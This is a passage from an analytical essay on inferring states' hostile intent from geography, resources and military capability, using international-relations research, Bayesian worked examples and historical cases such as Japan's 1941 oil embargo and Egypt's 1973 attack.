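Critics have complained that the fourth item, perceived intentions, makes the theory too easy to defend, because a historian who already knows which alliances formed can usually find a perception of hostility to match. That is a fair objection to the theory as an explanation of alliances. But it doesn't support the claim that intentions can be inferred from geography, capability and resources, because without perceived intentions the theory has trouble explaining the Cold War.

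Proximity can also lead a state to accommodate a powerful neighbor instead of resisting it. Walt thought weak states beside a great power were more likely than others to do this, especially if no ally could reach them in time. Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union twice, signed a treaty with it in 1948 and took care not to provoke it for the next four decades.

### Why neighbours fight

Neighbours fight far more often than distant states. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992), the best-known study of the question, examined every pair of states, or *dyad*, between 1816 and 1965 to find which pairs began wars. It tested seven conditions that theory and earlier evidence had linked to war: being close together, roughly equal in power, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced or highly militarized, and including a major power.

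Taken one at a time, the seven conditions mostly behaved as expected. The results changed when Bremer considered them together to see what each added with the others held fixed. A shared border was now the most important condition, followed in order by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy, of democracy and of overwhelming superiority on one side, and last by the presence of a major power. The effects of alliance and economic development had reversed, and heavy militarization was no longer on the list.

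Bremer's ranking does not explain why borders matter. According to Vasquez (1995), in *Why Do Neighbors Fight?*, researchers had long known that most wars begin between neighbours but thought the fact trivial, because it seemed to reflect only the opportunity to fight. Vasquez compared three explanations:

- *Proximity*: neighbours can reach each other, so they are able to fight.
- *Interaction*: neighbours have more dealings with each other, so they have more to quarrel about.
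- *Territoriality*: neighbours fight over land, and people are especially ready to use force over land.

Vasquez favoured territoriality and later found support for it in work with Marie Henehan. In *Territorial Disputes* (2001), they sorted military confrontations by what the states wanted to change, and found that disputes over territory were more likely to end in war than disputes over a government's policies or over who should govern. Disputes over policy led to war less often than chance would predict.

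Proximity explains war between neighbours by the limits on whom states can reach, interaction by the number of occasions they have to quarrel, and territoriality by their motives. None of these explanations lets an assessor infer hostility from a shared border alone. If Vasquez is right, an assessor should ask whether two neighbours have an unsettled claim to the same land. France and Germany fought over Alsace-Lorraine for generations and no longer dispute it, though they still share the border.

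Reed and Chiba (2010), in *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, tried to measure how much of the gap in conflict between neighbours and other pairs of states comes from visible differences between the two groups. They used data on 13,277 pairs from 1885 to 2000, and counted a pair as neighbours if it shared a land or river border or had less than 400 miles of water between them. They counted *militarized disputes*, in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force, rather than wars. In an average year, 6.3 per cent of neighbouring pairs began such a dispute, compared with 0.16 per cent of other pairs.

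Neighbouring states differ from other pairs of states in trade, alliances, type of government, balance of power and other characteristics. To measure how much these differences matter, Reed and Chiba borrowed a method economists use to study the pay gap between men and women. They constructed an imaginary pair with the typical characteristics of neighbours but the responses of non-neighbours. A change in the balance of power, for example, affected this pair's risk of a dispute only as much as it would for two distant states. The pair's estimated dispute rate was 1.4 per cent a year. Differences in visible characteristics therefore accounted for about 20 per cent of the gap in dispute rates between neighbours and non-neighbours, and the remaining 80 per cent came from neighbours responding differently to the same conditions.

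The 80 per cent may include the effects of factors that Reed and Chiba did not measure, just as the corresponding figure in studies of pay includes relevant unmeasured factors as well as discrimination. They did not include competing claims to territory, for example, and suggest that such claims may explain part of the difference in response. Fear could also explain some of it, since a government has more reason to react to a new army across the river than to one on another continent.

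Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, set out to replicate Bremer's study with updated data, and in his subtitle he questions whether democracies are so peaceful. Brochmann, Rød and Gleditsch (2012), in *International Borders and Conflict Revisited*, measured every land border from 1946 to 2001 and found that longer borders were associated with more low-intensity conflict. The link was strongest for conflicts active during the Cold War and in densely populated border regions. Most borders did not get shorter after the Cold War, so the effect of border length seems to depend on the politics of the time.

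### The chance of war in a single year

Bremer ranks borders first, but an assessor also needs to know how likely war between neighbours is in absolute terms. Reed and Chiba quote one earlier estimate that war is 300 times more likely between neighbours than between other states, and another that two-thirds of all full-scale wars since 1816 began between neighbours. An assessor can calculate a rough yearly base rate from Reed and Chiba's own figures.

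They count disputes, most of which never become wars. If one dispute in twenty does (an assumed figure), the rates are:

| Pair of states | New disputes per year | New wars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 6.3% | 0.32%, or about 1 in 320 |
| Others | 0.16% | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500 |

Neighbours are about 39 times as likely as other pairs to begin a dispute, and on this assumption they are also 39 times as likely to begin a war. (Reed and Chiba write that neighbours are "97% more likely" to have a dispute, but that figure is the gap as a share of the neighbours' own rate and greatly understates the difference.) Even so, an average pair of neighbours has a less than 1 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption, because even if one dispute in five became a war, the rate would be only about 1.3 per cent a year.

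People can confuse the share of conflicts that involve neighbours with the share of neighbours that have conflicts. In Reed and Chiba's data, neighbouring pairs make up only 4 per cent of the yearly observations, but the dispute rates imply that they began nearly two-thirds of the disputes. Even so, neighbouring pairs began no dispute in about 94 per cent of their yearly observations.

A low base rate also limits what a piece of intelligence can establish. Suppose an analyst receives a report that is twenty times as likely in a year when war with a neighbour begins as in a year when it doesn't. This is much stronger evidence than the tank divisions in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but it raises the probability of war only from 0.32 per cent to about 6 per cent.

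If a pair of neighbours had an independent 0.32 per cent risk of war each year, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one war in fifty years, which is high enough to matter when planning a navy. But the years are not independent, and the risk varies between pairs. The average for all neighbours is too low for India and Pakistan, which fought several wars in their first decades of independence, and too high for Norway and Sweden, which have not fought since 1814.

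The war rate also does not measure hostile intention. It includes wars that either side started, even out of fear, and leaves out hostile states that never attacked because they expected to lose. It therefore cannot substitute for *p*, the probability that a rival is expansionist, in the table of invented costs. A planner who thinks *p* is 30 per cent may still reasonably expect no war this year.

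### Greenland

Greenland is strong evidence that geography matters. It lies between North America and Europe, under the short Arctic routes that missiles would take between Russia and the eastern United States. Its capital, Nuuk, is closer to New York than to Copenhagen, although the island belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. American forces arrived there in 1941, the United States offered to buy it in 1946, and an American base still operates in the north. Yet Denmark regarded the United States as its protector throughout the Cold War and long afterwards.

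In its annual *Intelligence Outlook*, published in December 2025, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote that Washington was using tariff threats and other economic pressure to get its way and "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". According to High North News' *Denmark Sees US As Potential Security Concern*, this was the first time an annual report by a Danish intelligence agency had described the United States as a potential security concern. The Danish scholar Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen called the change "almost a seismic shift", as quoted in Thorsson (2025), *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in ‘seismic shift’*.

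The service did not conclude that the United States had become an enemy, and its director, Thomas Ahrenkiel, still called it Denmark's closest ally and most important partner. In *The Silk Gloves Are off and Europe Is in the Splits*, Holm mocks the combination of this description and the service's assessment as acrobatic. But the two are compatible, because an ally can provide most of a country's protection and still be willing to threaten it over one island.

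Three of Walt's four sources of threat had hardly changed. The United States was already vastly stronger than Denmark, close to Greenland and able to land troops there. The Danish estimate of American intentions had changed, probably because of what Americans had recently said and done. NDTV's *Danish Intelligence Says US Now A Possible Security Risk* reports that President Trump had repeatedly suggested taking control of Greenland and had not ruled out force. Washington had also adopted a new National Security Strategy that gave priority to its own hemisphere, which, according to High North News' *Danish Intelligence Warns U.S. “Hemispheric Approach” Raises Arctic Security Uncertainty*, created doubts in Copenhagen about America's long-term role in the Arctic.

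The offer of 1946 shows that American interest in Greenland is old, but the United States could have seized the island at almost any time in the following eighty years and did not. An assessor who predicted a seizure from the map alone would have been wrong every year from 1946 to 2025. This record counts against a reply that someone who accepts the inference claim could make, that Greenland's location had revealed American intentions all along and the Danes were slow to notice. The Danes changed their estimate in 2025, but American intentions remain uncertain, so the new estimate may also turn out to be wrong.

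Location matters in combination with things that change. The Danish service attributed the growing American interest in Greenland to sharper rivalry between the great powers in the Arctic. If Greenland were somewhere else, the same rivalry would have given Washington little reason to care about it. Location can therefore help explain why an American president wanted Greenland rather than, say, the Faroe Islands, which also belong to the Danish kingdom. But because Greenland's location was the same in 2015 as in 2025, it can't explain why Danish analysts became worried when they did.

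The statistics on neighbours have the same limitation. They compare pairs of states, so an assessor can use them to decide which pairs deserve more attention, and a shared border or a strategic island should raise the base rate. But the assessor should count that fact only once, at the start. Any later rise in the estimate has to come from something that has happened since, such as a speech, a new railway or the retreat of the sea ice. For example, a Danish analyst who used only the map would have assessed the United States the same way in 2015 and 2025.

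## What resources say about intent

A state's resources change faster than its geography. Mines run out, factories open and suppliers cut off their customers, so resources might help explain why an analyst should worry more this year than last. But analysts use resources in two arguments that point in opposite directions. In one, abundance suggests an ability to attack, because a state with plenty of oil, factories and people can build and supply large forces. In the other, scarcity suggests a desire to attack, because a state that lacks oil may want someone else's.

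An analyst can find any state threatening by arguing that an oil-rich rival is dangerous because it can pay for a war and that an oil-poor rival is dangerous because it needs one. But under Bayes' rule, if learning that a rival has plenty of oil raises the probability that it is hostile, learning that it has little must lower that probability.

### Gross and net power

Mearsheimer uses the term *latent power* for the wealth and population from which a state can build military forces. Political scientists have often measured something close to it with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The index has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, when American fleets could operate off the Chinese coast but China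 could not do the same off California.

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such totals count what a country has but leave out what it must spend to keep going. A huge, poor population produces a great deal and consumes most of it, and its government must also police and defend it. Beckley calls what remains after these costs *net* resources. Few historical records show the costs directly, so he estimates net resources from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year:

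net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

This equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous one scores half as high.

China and Japan in 1937, when Japan began its full-scale invasion, show the difference. The table uses rounded estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars.

| 1937 | GDP | GDP per person | Product (China = 1) |
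|---|---|---|---|
| China | $300 billion | $580 | 1 |
| Japan | $165 billion | $2,300 | 2.2 |
| United States | $830 billion | $6,400 | 31 |

China's total GDP was nearly twice Japan's, but Japan was more than twice as strong by Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person. Within sixteen months Japan had taken Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing, Guangzhou and Wuhan. It could not end the war, though, so China's size counted for more than the formula allows. The formula is a convenient approximation, and its users give it varying importance. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of an Australian index of power in Asia, forecasts this measure for 2035 but gives it a weight of only 0.83 per cent.

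Both gross and net resource totals measure ability rather than intent. By the figures for 1937, Japan had about one-fourteenth of America's net resources, yet it attacked the United States in 1941.

### The expectation of being cut off

Liberal theorists of international politics hold that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Many realists reply that a state dependent on imports is vulnerable and may seize what it needs in order to stop depending on others. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, finds considerable evidence for both claims.

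In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the American political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the view that economic dependence favours peace with the view that it favours war. He thinks the outcome depends on a state's "expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book. A dependent state that expects to go on trading has much to lose by fighting. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it may fight while it still can.

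In a simplified form, let *q* be the probability, as the state's leaders see it, that trade will continue:

value of peace = *q* × gains from trade − (1 − *q*) × cost of being cut off

Suppose that a moderately dependent state gains 40 from trade and would lose 60 if cut off. A heavily dependent one gains 80 and would lose 120. Each expects a war to cost it 30 overall. (All the figures are invented.)

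| | Value of peace at *q* = 0.9 | Value of peace at *q* = 0.2 | War looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately dependent | 30 | −40 | *q* < 0.30 |
| Heavily dependent | 60 | −80 | *q* < 0.45 |

Greater dependence on imports makes peace more attractive to leaders who are confident of their supplies and less attractive to leaders who are not. An analyst who knows only how much a country imports therefore can't tell whether its dependence makes peace more or less attractive.

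Statistical research gives the liberal side some support. According to *Desperate Measures* (2020), most modern studies find that trade between two states modestly deters war between them, but scholars dispute the finding, partly because enemies often keep trading during a war.

Copeland's theory also assumes that states mainly want security, as Hu (2021) points out, so it applies less well to a government that wants glory or wealth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that work like Copeland's does not trace trade expectations to objective features of the international system. This is a serious difficulty for an assessor, because customs records show dependence, but *q* is a belief held by foreign leaders and may be as hard to find out as their intentions. One advantage is that the assessor's own government may be the supplier whose behaviour those leaders are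 trying to predict.

### Japan's oil in 1941

In 1940 the United States produced about 4 million barrels of oil a day, over 60 per cent of world output, while Japan produced about 7,000, according to JPT's *A Study of the Role of Oil in World War II*. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, puts Japan's consumption in 1941 at over 32 million barrels, more than 90 per cent of it imported. Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels and reserved 29 million of them for the navy. Financial History (2020) reports that about 80 per cent of Japan's oil came from the United States in 1937.

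Without imports, Japan would have had its stocks and about 3 million barrels a year of domestic production. At the 1941 rate of use, the stocks would have lasted

54 / (32 − 3) ≈ 1.9 years

This is close to the two years that the Japanese themselves predicted, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Foreign observers were less certain. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) summarises a report by the American naval attaché in Tokyo, whose sources put the total stock at 6 million to 10.8 million tons, or 42 to 76 million barrels at roughly seven barrels to the ton. The attaché thought the higher figure was closer to the truth, but that much oil would have lasted Japan several months longer than its actual stock.

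Japan could buy American oil until the summer of 1941. According to a U.S. State Department document, officials licensed about 22 million barrels of crude for export to Japan after July 1940, more than Japan had obtained from the United States in any year of its war with China. About three-quarters of this had not yet left port when the document was written.

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets, and oil shipments stopped. Historians disagree about how far American leaders intended the oil cutoff. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes it mainly to Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, who refused Japan the licences it needed to pay in dollars while President Roosevelt was away. Roosevelt let the decision stand when he returned. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and resulted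 from a policy dating back to the years just after the First World War. On either account, the leaders in Tokyo had little reason to expect more American oil.

JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, describes a growing belief within the army that Japan might run out of resources. According to the Star-Advertiser, Washington would resume trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew its forces from China and Indochina. Time's *Japan*, a report published two months into the embargo, said Japan must "move or renounce her imperialist ambitions" before its oil was gone. At that point, Prince Konoye's government still hoped to persuade the Americans to relent. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

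The timing fits Copeland's theory. Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, then attacked within five months of losing access. Its expectations of future trade changed in those months, while its need for oil stayed much the same.

However, Japan was partly responsible for those expectations. It lost its supply because it had invaded its neighbours, and it needed so much oil partly because it was fighting in China. Financial History also describes the admirals as coveting the oilfields of the Indies well before the embargo, so the embargo probably did not create that ambition. It seems to have made Japan decide to act on it by a deadline. In Yarhi-Milo's terms, Japan's intentions towards the Indies may have been opportunistic before July 1941 and expansionist afterwards.

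An embargo affects both factors in Singer's formula, capability and intent. The 1941 oil embargo lowered Japan's capability slowly, by about 2.4 million barrels a month, but raised its intent almost at once. Japan's fleet would never have more fuel than it had in 1941, so leaders who thought war likely had a reason to start it soon.

The Americans who favoured the embargo expected it to restrain Japan. Acheson said that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster for Japan. Japan attacked anyway, and the result was the disaster he had predicted. Admiral Stark, the head of the US Navy, had warned Roosevelt that an oil embargo would be dangerous, according to an account published by the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) concludes that the Americans overrated sanctions as a deterrent and underrated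 fear and honour in Japanese calculations.

The threat of an embargo can restrain a dependent state because the state still has supplies to lose. Once the embargo begins, it restrains the state only if the leaders believe that complying would restore trade and would harm them less than war. For Japan's leaders, complying meant giving up four years of conquest. Later embargoes, including export controls on advanced chips, also restrain a state only if its leaders hold these two beliefs.

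### Oil exporters that start conflicts

In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, Colgan (2010) counted militarized disputes, as Reed and Chiba did, and found that *petrostates* took part in them more often than other states from 1945 to 2001. Petrostates are countries where net oil exports bring in at least 10 per cent of GDP. The finding suggests that scarcity isn't the main link between oil and war, because if it were, countries with plenty of oil to sell should be relatively peaceful.

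The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are Oil-Producing States Prone to War* reports Colgan's finding that petrostates were 56 per cent more likely than other states to become involved in a conflict and 94 per cent more likely to start one. It calls these conflicts wars, but Colgan counted disputes. The higher figure for starting conflicts is evidence against the idea that petrostates fight mainly because others try to steal their oil.

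Colgan attributes much of the pattern to one kind of petrostate. Leaders who came to power by revolution tend to accept large risks, and oil money helps them survive at home when a foreign adventure goes badly. Orttung, in *Does Oil Lead to International Conflict*, reports that revolutionary petrostates engaged in conflict at more than three times the rate of comparable states. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also export a great deal of oil, but Hagerdal (2021) describes them as status quo powers that have started few disputes. (Saudi Arabia and the Emirates did intervene in Yemen's civil war in 2015, so the label suits them less well than it once did.)

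It is uncertain how much of this is due to oil. A New Security Beat review of Colgan's book notes that, in his statistics, revolutionary governments were more likely to start conflicts whether or not they had oil. But Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, reanalysed Colgan's work and another study and found that petrostates had significantly more disputes when oil prices were high. Prices can double without any change of government, so his result is better evidence that the money itself matters. It fits the view that oil revenue makes it easier for a government to act on ambitions it already has.

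### How rarely states fight to take oil

Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, examined the claim that states fight to seize oil. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, summarises her study of 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas, or that people believed to contain it. The conflicts ranged from brief border violations to the world wars. For each, she asked whether the states were fighting for the oil or merely fighting where oil happened to be. She sorted the cases in which oil mattered as follows:

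- *Classic oil wars*, major conflicts that states fight to obtain oil: none.
- *Oil gambits*, in which a state that fears for its survival seizes foreign oil as a last resort: one, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.
- *Oil campaigns*, attacks on oil regions during a war that began for other reasons: a few, including Germany's drive into the Caucasus and Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies.
- *Oil spats*, brief and mostly bloodless clashes over oil: about twenty, none of which grew into a larger armed conflict.

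Even Iraq invaded Kuwait out of fear as well as greed. Captured Iraqi records show that Saddam Hussein believed the United States was determined to remove him and was using Kuwait's oil policy to ruin Iraq. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion to her book on the subject, Meierding adds that the American military presence in the Gulf had strengthened this belief. An analyst who explained the invasion by Iraq's need for money alone would have missed this fear, which is the mechanism of the security dilemma.

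Meierding attributes the rarity of classic oil wars to the difficulty of profiting from conquest. An invader may wreck the wells it wants and then has to control a hostile population. Other states may punish it, and foreign companies may refuse to invest in the conquered fields. Buying oil is usually much cheaper. She notes that states avoided classic oil wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145.

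Meierding's count of zero depends partly on her definitions. She treats Japan's attack on the Indies as a continuation of its war with China, but it also brought Japan into war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Walker (2024), in *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance*, calls the Pacific conflict a resource war. The two accounts differ mainly over where one war ends and another begins. That distinction would have made no difference to a Dutch official in Java in 1941. Meierding's finding does show, however, that Japan's need for oil led to conquest only when combined with a war it was already fighting.

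Her data also end in 2010. A recent encyclopedia entry, *Oil war*, lists the 2026 American intervention in Venezuela as one. Even if that label is right, the United States was then the world's largest oil producer, so an analyst looking for states short of oil would have overlooked it.

### Need as evidence

Many states with no thought of conquest import oil, and this puts a ceiling on what the need for oil can reveal. Even if every state that plans to seize oil needs it, the top number in the likelihood ratio is only 1. If 80 per cent of the states without such a plan are importers (an assumed figure), the ratio cannot exceed

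1 / 0.8 = 1.25

If one state in a hundred plans a seizure, learning that a particular state imports its oil raises the probability that it plans one from 1 per cent to at most about 1.25 per cent.

States can meet the same resource need by buying from more suppliers, building up stocks, finding substitutes or using less. After China began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals in April 2025, American manufacturers were badly short of magnets within weeks. Washington negotiated with Beijing for supplies, and that July the Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which runs an American rare-earth mine.

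Meierding found that leaders launched oil campaigns, and the one oil gambit, only after exhausting their other ways of getting oil. An analyst can therefore learn more about intent from the failure of those alternatives than from the need for oil. Japan, for example, had little success making liquid fuel from coal, and by August 1941 it could no longer buy oil from its main supplier.

Stockpiling is harder to interpret, because a state will store oil both when it fears an embargo and when it is planning a war and expects an embargo to follow. Japan's 54 million barrels allowed it to wait and negotiate for a time, but also fuelled the fleet that sailed to Pearl Harbor.

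## What military capability says about intent

A government's armed forces should be better evidence of its intentions than its geography or resources, because it chooses to build them. But governments also build armies out of fear, which makes their intentions harder to infer.

In his 1907 memorandum, Crowe called the German navy "seemingly corroborative evidence" of a plan to dominate Europe and then the world, since such a plan was perhaps the only consistent explanation for Germany's tenacity in building it. But within a few pages he remarked that Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford "in either case", with or without such a plan, so the ships alone could not show whether the plan existed.

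### A build-up and some landing craft

Such a build-up is weak evidence for the same reason as the tank divisions in the earlier example. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that one rival in five is expansionist, and that a build-up has a probability of 0.9 from an expansionist state and 0.7 from a security-seeking one. The odds after a build-up are:

1/4 × (0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 equal a probability of about 24 per cent, only four percentage points higher than before. That is still below the 27 per cent or so at which guarding became the better policy in the earlier table of costs.

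Now suppose the rival masses landing craft opposite a neighbour's island. An expansionist state would do this with a probability of 0.6 and a security-seeking one with a probability of only 0.1, since landing craft are of little use for defending one's own coast. Then:

0.32 × (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 1.93

The probability of expansionism rises to about 66 per cent. The landing craft cost far less than the rest of the build-up, but they are much stronger evidence because few security-seeking states would want them.

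Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the observations are independent, meaning that within each kind of state, those that build up are no more likely than the others to mass landing craft. That is hard to believe. At the other extreme, only states that are already building up would mass landing craft. The landing craft would then imply the build-up, and the assessor should count only the ratio of 6, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. Multiplying both ratios causes only a small error here because the build-up was weak evidence. The error could be very large if an analyst multiplied the ratios for a dozen signs that all followed from a single order to mobilise.

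On the same figures, restraint is more informative than arming. If the rival does not build up, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.3, and the probability of expansionism falls from 20 per cent to about 8. This is one reason governments sometimes offer arms reductions as reassurance.

### Jervis's four cases

The weakest number in the example is the 0.7, which is a guess about what a frightened state would do. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* gives some help with it. He asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether the forces a state needs for defence look different from those it needs for attack. The answers produce four cases:

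| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look the same** | 1. Both kinds of state buy the same arms and are tempted to strike first. | 2. Both kinds buy the same arms, but a security-seeking state can manage with fewer. |
| **Forces look different** | 3. A security-seeking state can buy defensive arms, but they are expensive for the protection they give. | 4. A security-seeking state buys defensive arms and is fairly safe. |

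Capability is least informative about intent in case 1. Even a state that wants only to keep what it has must prepare to attack, and may attack first, so almost everything an assessor could observe is about as likely from such a state as from an expansionist one. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this case.

In Jervis's case 2, which he thinks fits most of history, the kind of weapon a state builds reveals little about its intent, but the quantity reveals something. Suppose one state adds 20 units of force and its neighbour needs only half as much to restore its own safety. The neighbour adds 10, the first state responds with 5, and the additions keep halving, so the total stays below 40. A rival that keeps building well beyond this point gives the assessor reason to suspect that it wants more than safety. Jervis warns, though, that the rival may just be more frightened than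 the assessor thinks it should be, and that treating it as an aggressor could cause a conflict neither side wanted.

Military capability is most informative about intent in Case 4, because an aggressor has to buy weapons that a contented state has no reason to own. Case 3 is the next most informative. Offensive arms are a weaker warning there, because some security-seeking states will give up on costly defences and decide to strike first.

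Offensive and defensive capabilities are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which would hinder both an invader and a Russian army advancing abroad, so the tracks were a fairly clear defensive measure. Nuclear missiles were harder to classify. Jervis noted in 1978 that a state could use land-based missiles either to retaliate against cities or to destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so having many of them was weak evidence of its intentions. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not find enemy submarines. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would therefore also need anti-submarine forces, and a state content with the status quo could show restraint by doing without them. But the United States also wanted such forces to protect its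 shipping in a long European war, so a Soviet analyst could not safely conclude from them that it was planning a first strike. By the 1990s American submarine-launched missiles were accurate enough to threaten missile silos, and the distinction between them and land-based missiles had largely disappeared.

Leaders' beliefs about weapons also matter more than what the weapons can do. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence a huge advantage in 1914, so Europe was much closer to case 4 than its generals knew. An analyst who understood this could have misread every army on the Continent, taking plans for rapid attack as proof of greed when the planners thought attack was the only way to be safe.

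However, analysts shouldn't assume that fear explains every build-up. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis had argued in a later article that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### Size, composition, location and readiness

Lord Selborne, Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty, had studied the German fleet more closely than Crowe. He told the Cabinet in 1902 that its composition showed Germany had designed it for a possible war with Britain. Its battleships were suited to the North Sea and could do little for German colonies, which was better evidence of intent than the number of ships. But Admiral Tirpitz, who built the fleet, justified it partly as a way to deter a British attack, and a fleet built only for deterrence would also have had to be able to fight in the North Sea. The fleet's composition was therefore clearer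 evidence of Germany's likely enemy than of its purpose in building the fleet.

The location and readiness of forces usually reveal more about a particular attack. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst in American intelligence for decades, wrote a handbook on the subject for her colleagues in the early 1970s. She distinguished an *indicator*, a step an adversary might take before attacking, from an *indication*, evidence that it has taken that step. Calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that all of a town's bus drivers have received call-up papers would be an indication.

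American agencies kept long lists of indicators that war was coming. Over time they removed some very slow preparations, such as building submarines, because these had little bearing on whether war was near. They kept others, such as moving ammunition and fuel forward. A country can maintain a large army for decades at a tolerable cost, but keeping reservists away from work or divisions on the border soon becomes very expensive. A security-seeking state has little reason to do this in quiet times. In a crisis it has much more reason, because it may expect to be attacked, so the same movements are weaker evidence that it intends to attack.

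Grabo thought an extraordinary build-up was often the most important single indication of intent. She meant sudden redeployments, with mobilisation and massive movements of supplies. The tank-counting example concerned the growth of an army, so it doesn't contradict her. She asked sceptics to imagine the German High Command in 1944 looking across the Channel at the Allied forces in Britain and concluding that nobody could judge their purpose. She admitted that this was an extreme case. Germany and the Allies were already at war, so an attack was likely even without the evidence of the build-up.

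Grabo's own examples show how hard it can be to infer intent from military preparations in peacetime. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited there for more than three months. An analyst who had predicted an invasion in May would have seemed wrong by July, though Moscow may well have already intended to invade if the Czechoslovak government did not give way. Grabo argued that a state may gather its forces intending to use them and then not need to, because its opponent concedes. She thought the United States would probably have attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962 if Moscow had not agreed to remove the missiles.

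A massed army is good evidence that a government is prepared to use force, but weaker evidence that it has decided to. Governments that watched the same Russian forces gather around Ukraine before February 2022 drew opposite conclusions about Russia's intent.

Grabo also disputed the common belief that capabilities are easy to measure and only intentions are obscure. Chinese deployments in Manchuria before the November 1950 offensive in Korea were probably at least twice as large as most American estimates. In the 1950s the Americans also greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In Vietnam they could often tell that an offensive was coming, but not how well supplied it would be.

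Lists of indicators do not solve these problems. In Grabo's experience, an analyst would see only a fraction of the listed items even before a real attack, and checking them off had never produced a warning. New signs might become less frequent in the last week or two before an attack because the attacker had finished preparing, so someone who read only the latest reports could believe the danger was passing.

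### Egypt's missing bombers

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had beaten both of them in six days in 1967. The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise largely on military intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to a theory known as "the conception". The theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt was still waiting for the aircraft and long-range missiles it needed, so Israeli analysts concluded that neither country would attack.

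Israel inferred from Egypt's lack of long-range bombers that Egypt did not intend to go to war. The inference relied on good information about what Egyptian leaders had earlier thought they needed for a war to recover much of Sinai, which Israel had taken in 1967. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, protected by anti-aircraft missiles it already had, and this would start a political process to recover the rest. Egypt had enough weapons for this plan, which did not require long-range bombers.

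An example with invented numbers shows where the reasoning failed. Suppose an Israeli analyst gives a 10 per cent chance to a large war that needs bombers, 5 per cent to a limited war that does not, and 85 per cent to no war. Egypt lacks the bombers, which rules out the large war and raises the chance of the limited one slightly, to 5 in 90, or 5.6 per cent. Then Egypt deploys along the canal on an unprecedented scale. If the chance of such a deployment is 90 per cent before a limited war and 10 per cent otherwise, the chance of war rises to about 35 per cent. An analyst who had never considered a limited war would have started it at zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

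The intelligence branch did receive numerous warnings. The Agranat Commission recounts that analysts explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like those of previous years, and the Syrian one as defensive. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low". They had some reason to be sceptical. Egypt had also seemed to be preparing for war that spring, and the Israeli army had taken expensive precautions, while Major-General Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, had correctly judged war unlikely. But the reasons Egypt did not go to war that spring might not have applied in October, so the episode was weak support for the conception.

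American analysts made a similar mistake. According to Cohen and Davis (2012), Israeli and American agencies both thought an Arab attack illogical because Israel was so much stronger, and the American government assumed until the last moment that Israeli deterrence would hold. *Combating Surprise* (Batchelder) quotes an American post-mortem that called the analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Israel was stronger, and it won the fighting after heavy losses. But Sadat did not need to defeat the Israeli army to get what he wanted, so Israel's superiority was poor evidence about whether he would attack.

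### Iran's uranium

American intelligence assessed Iran's capability and its intent separately in 2025. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. She also said that Iran was not building a weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

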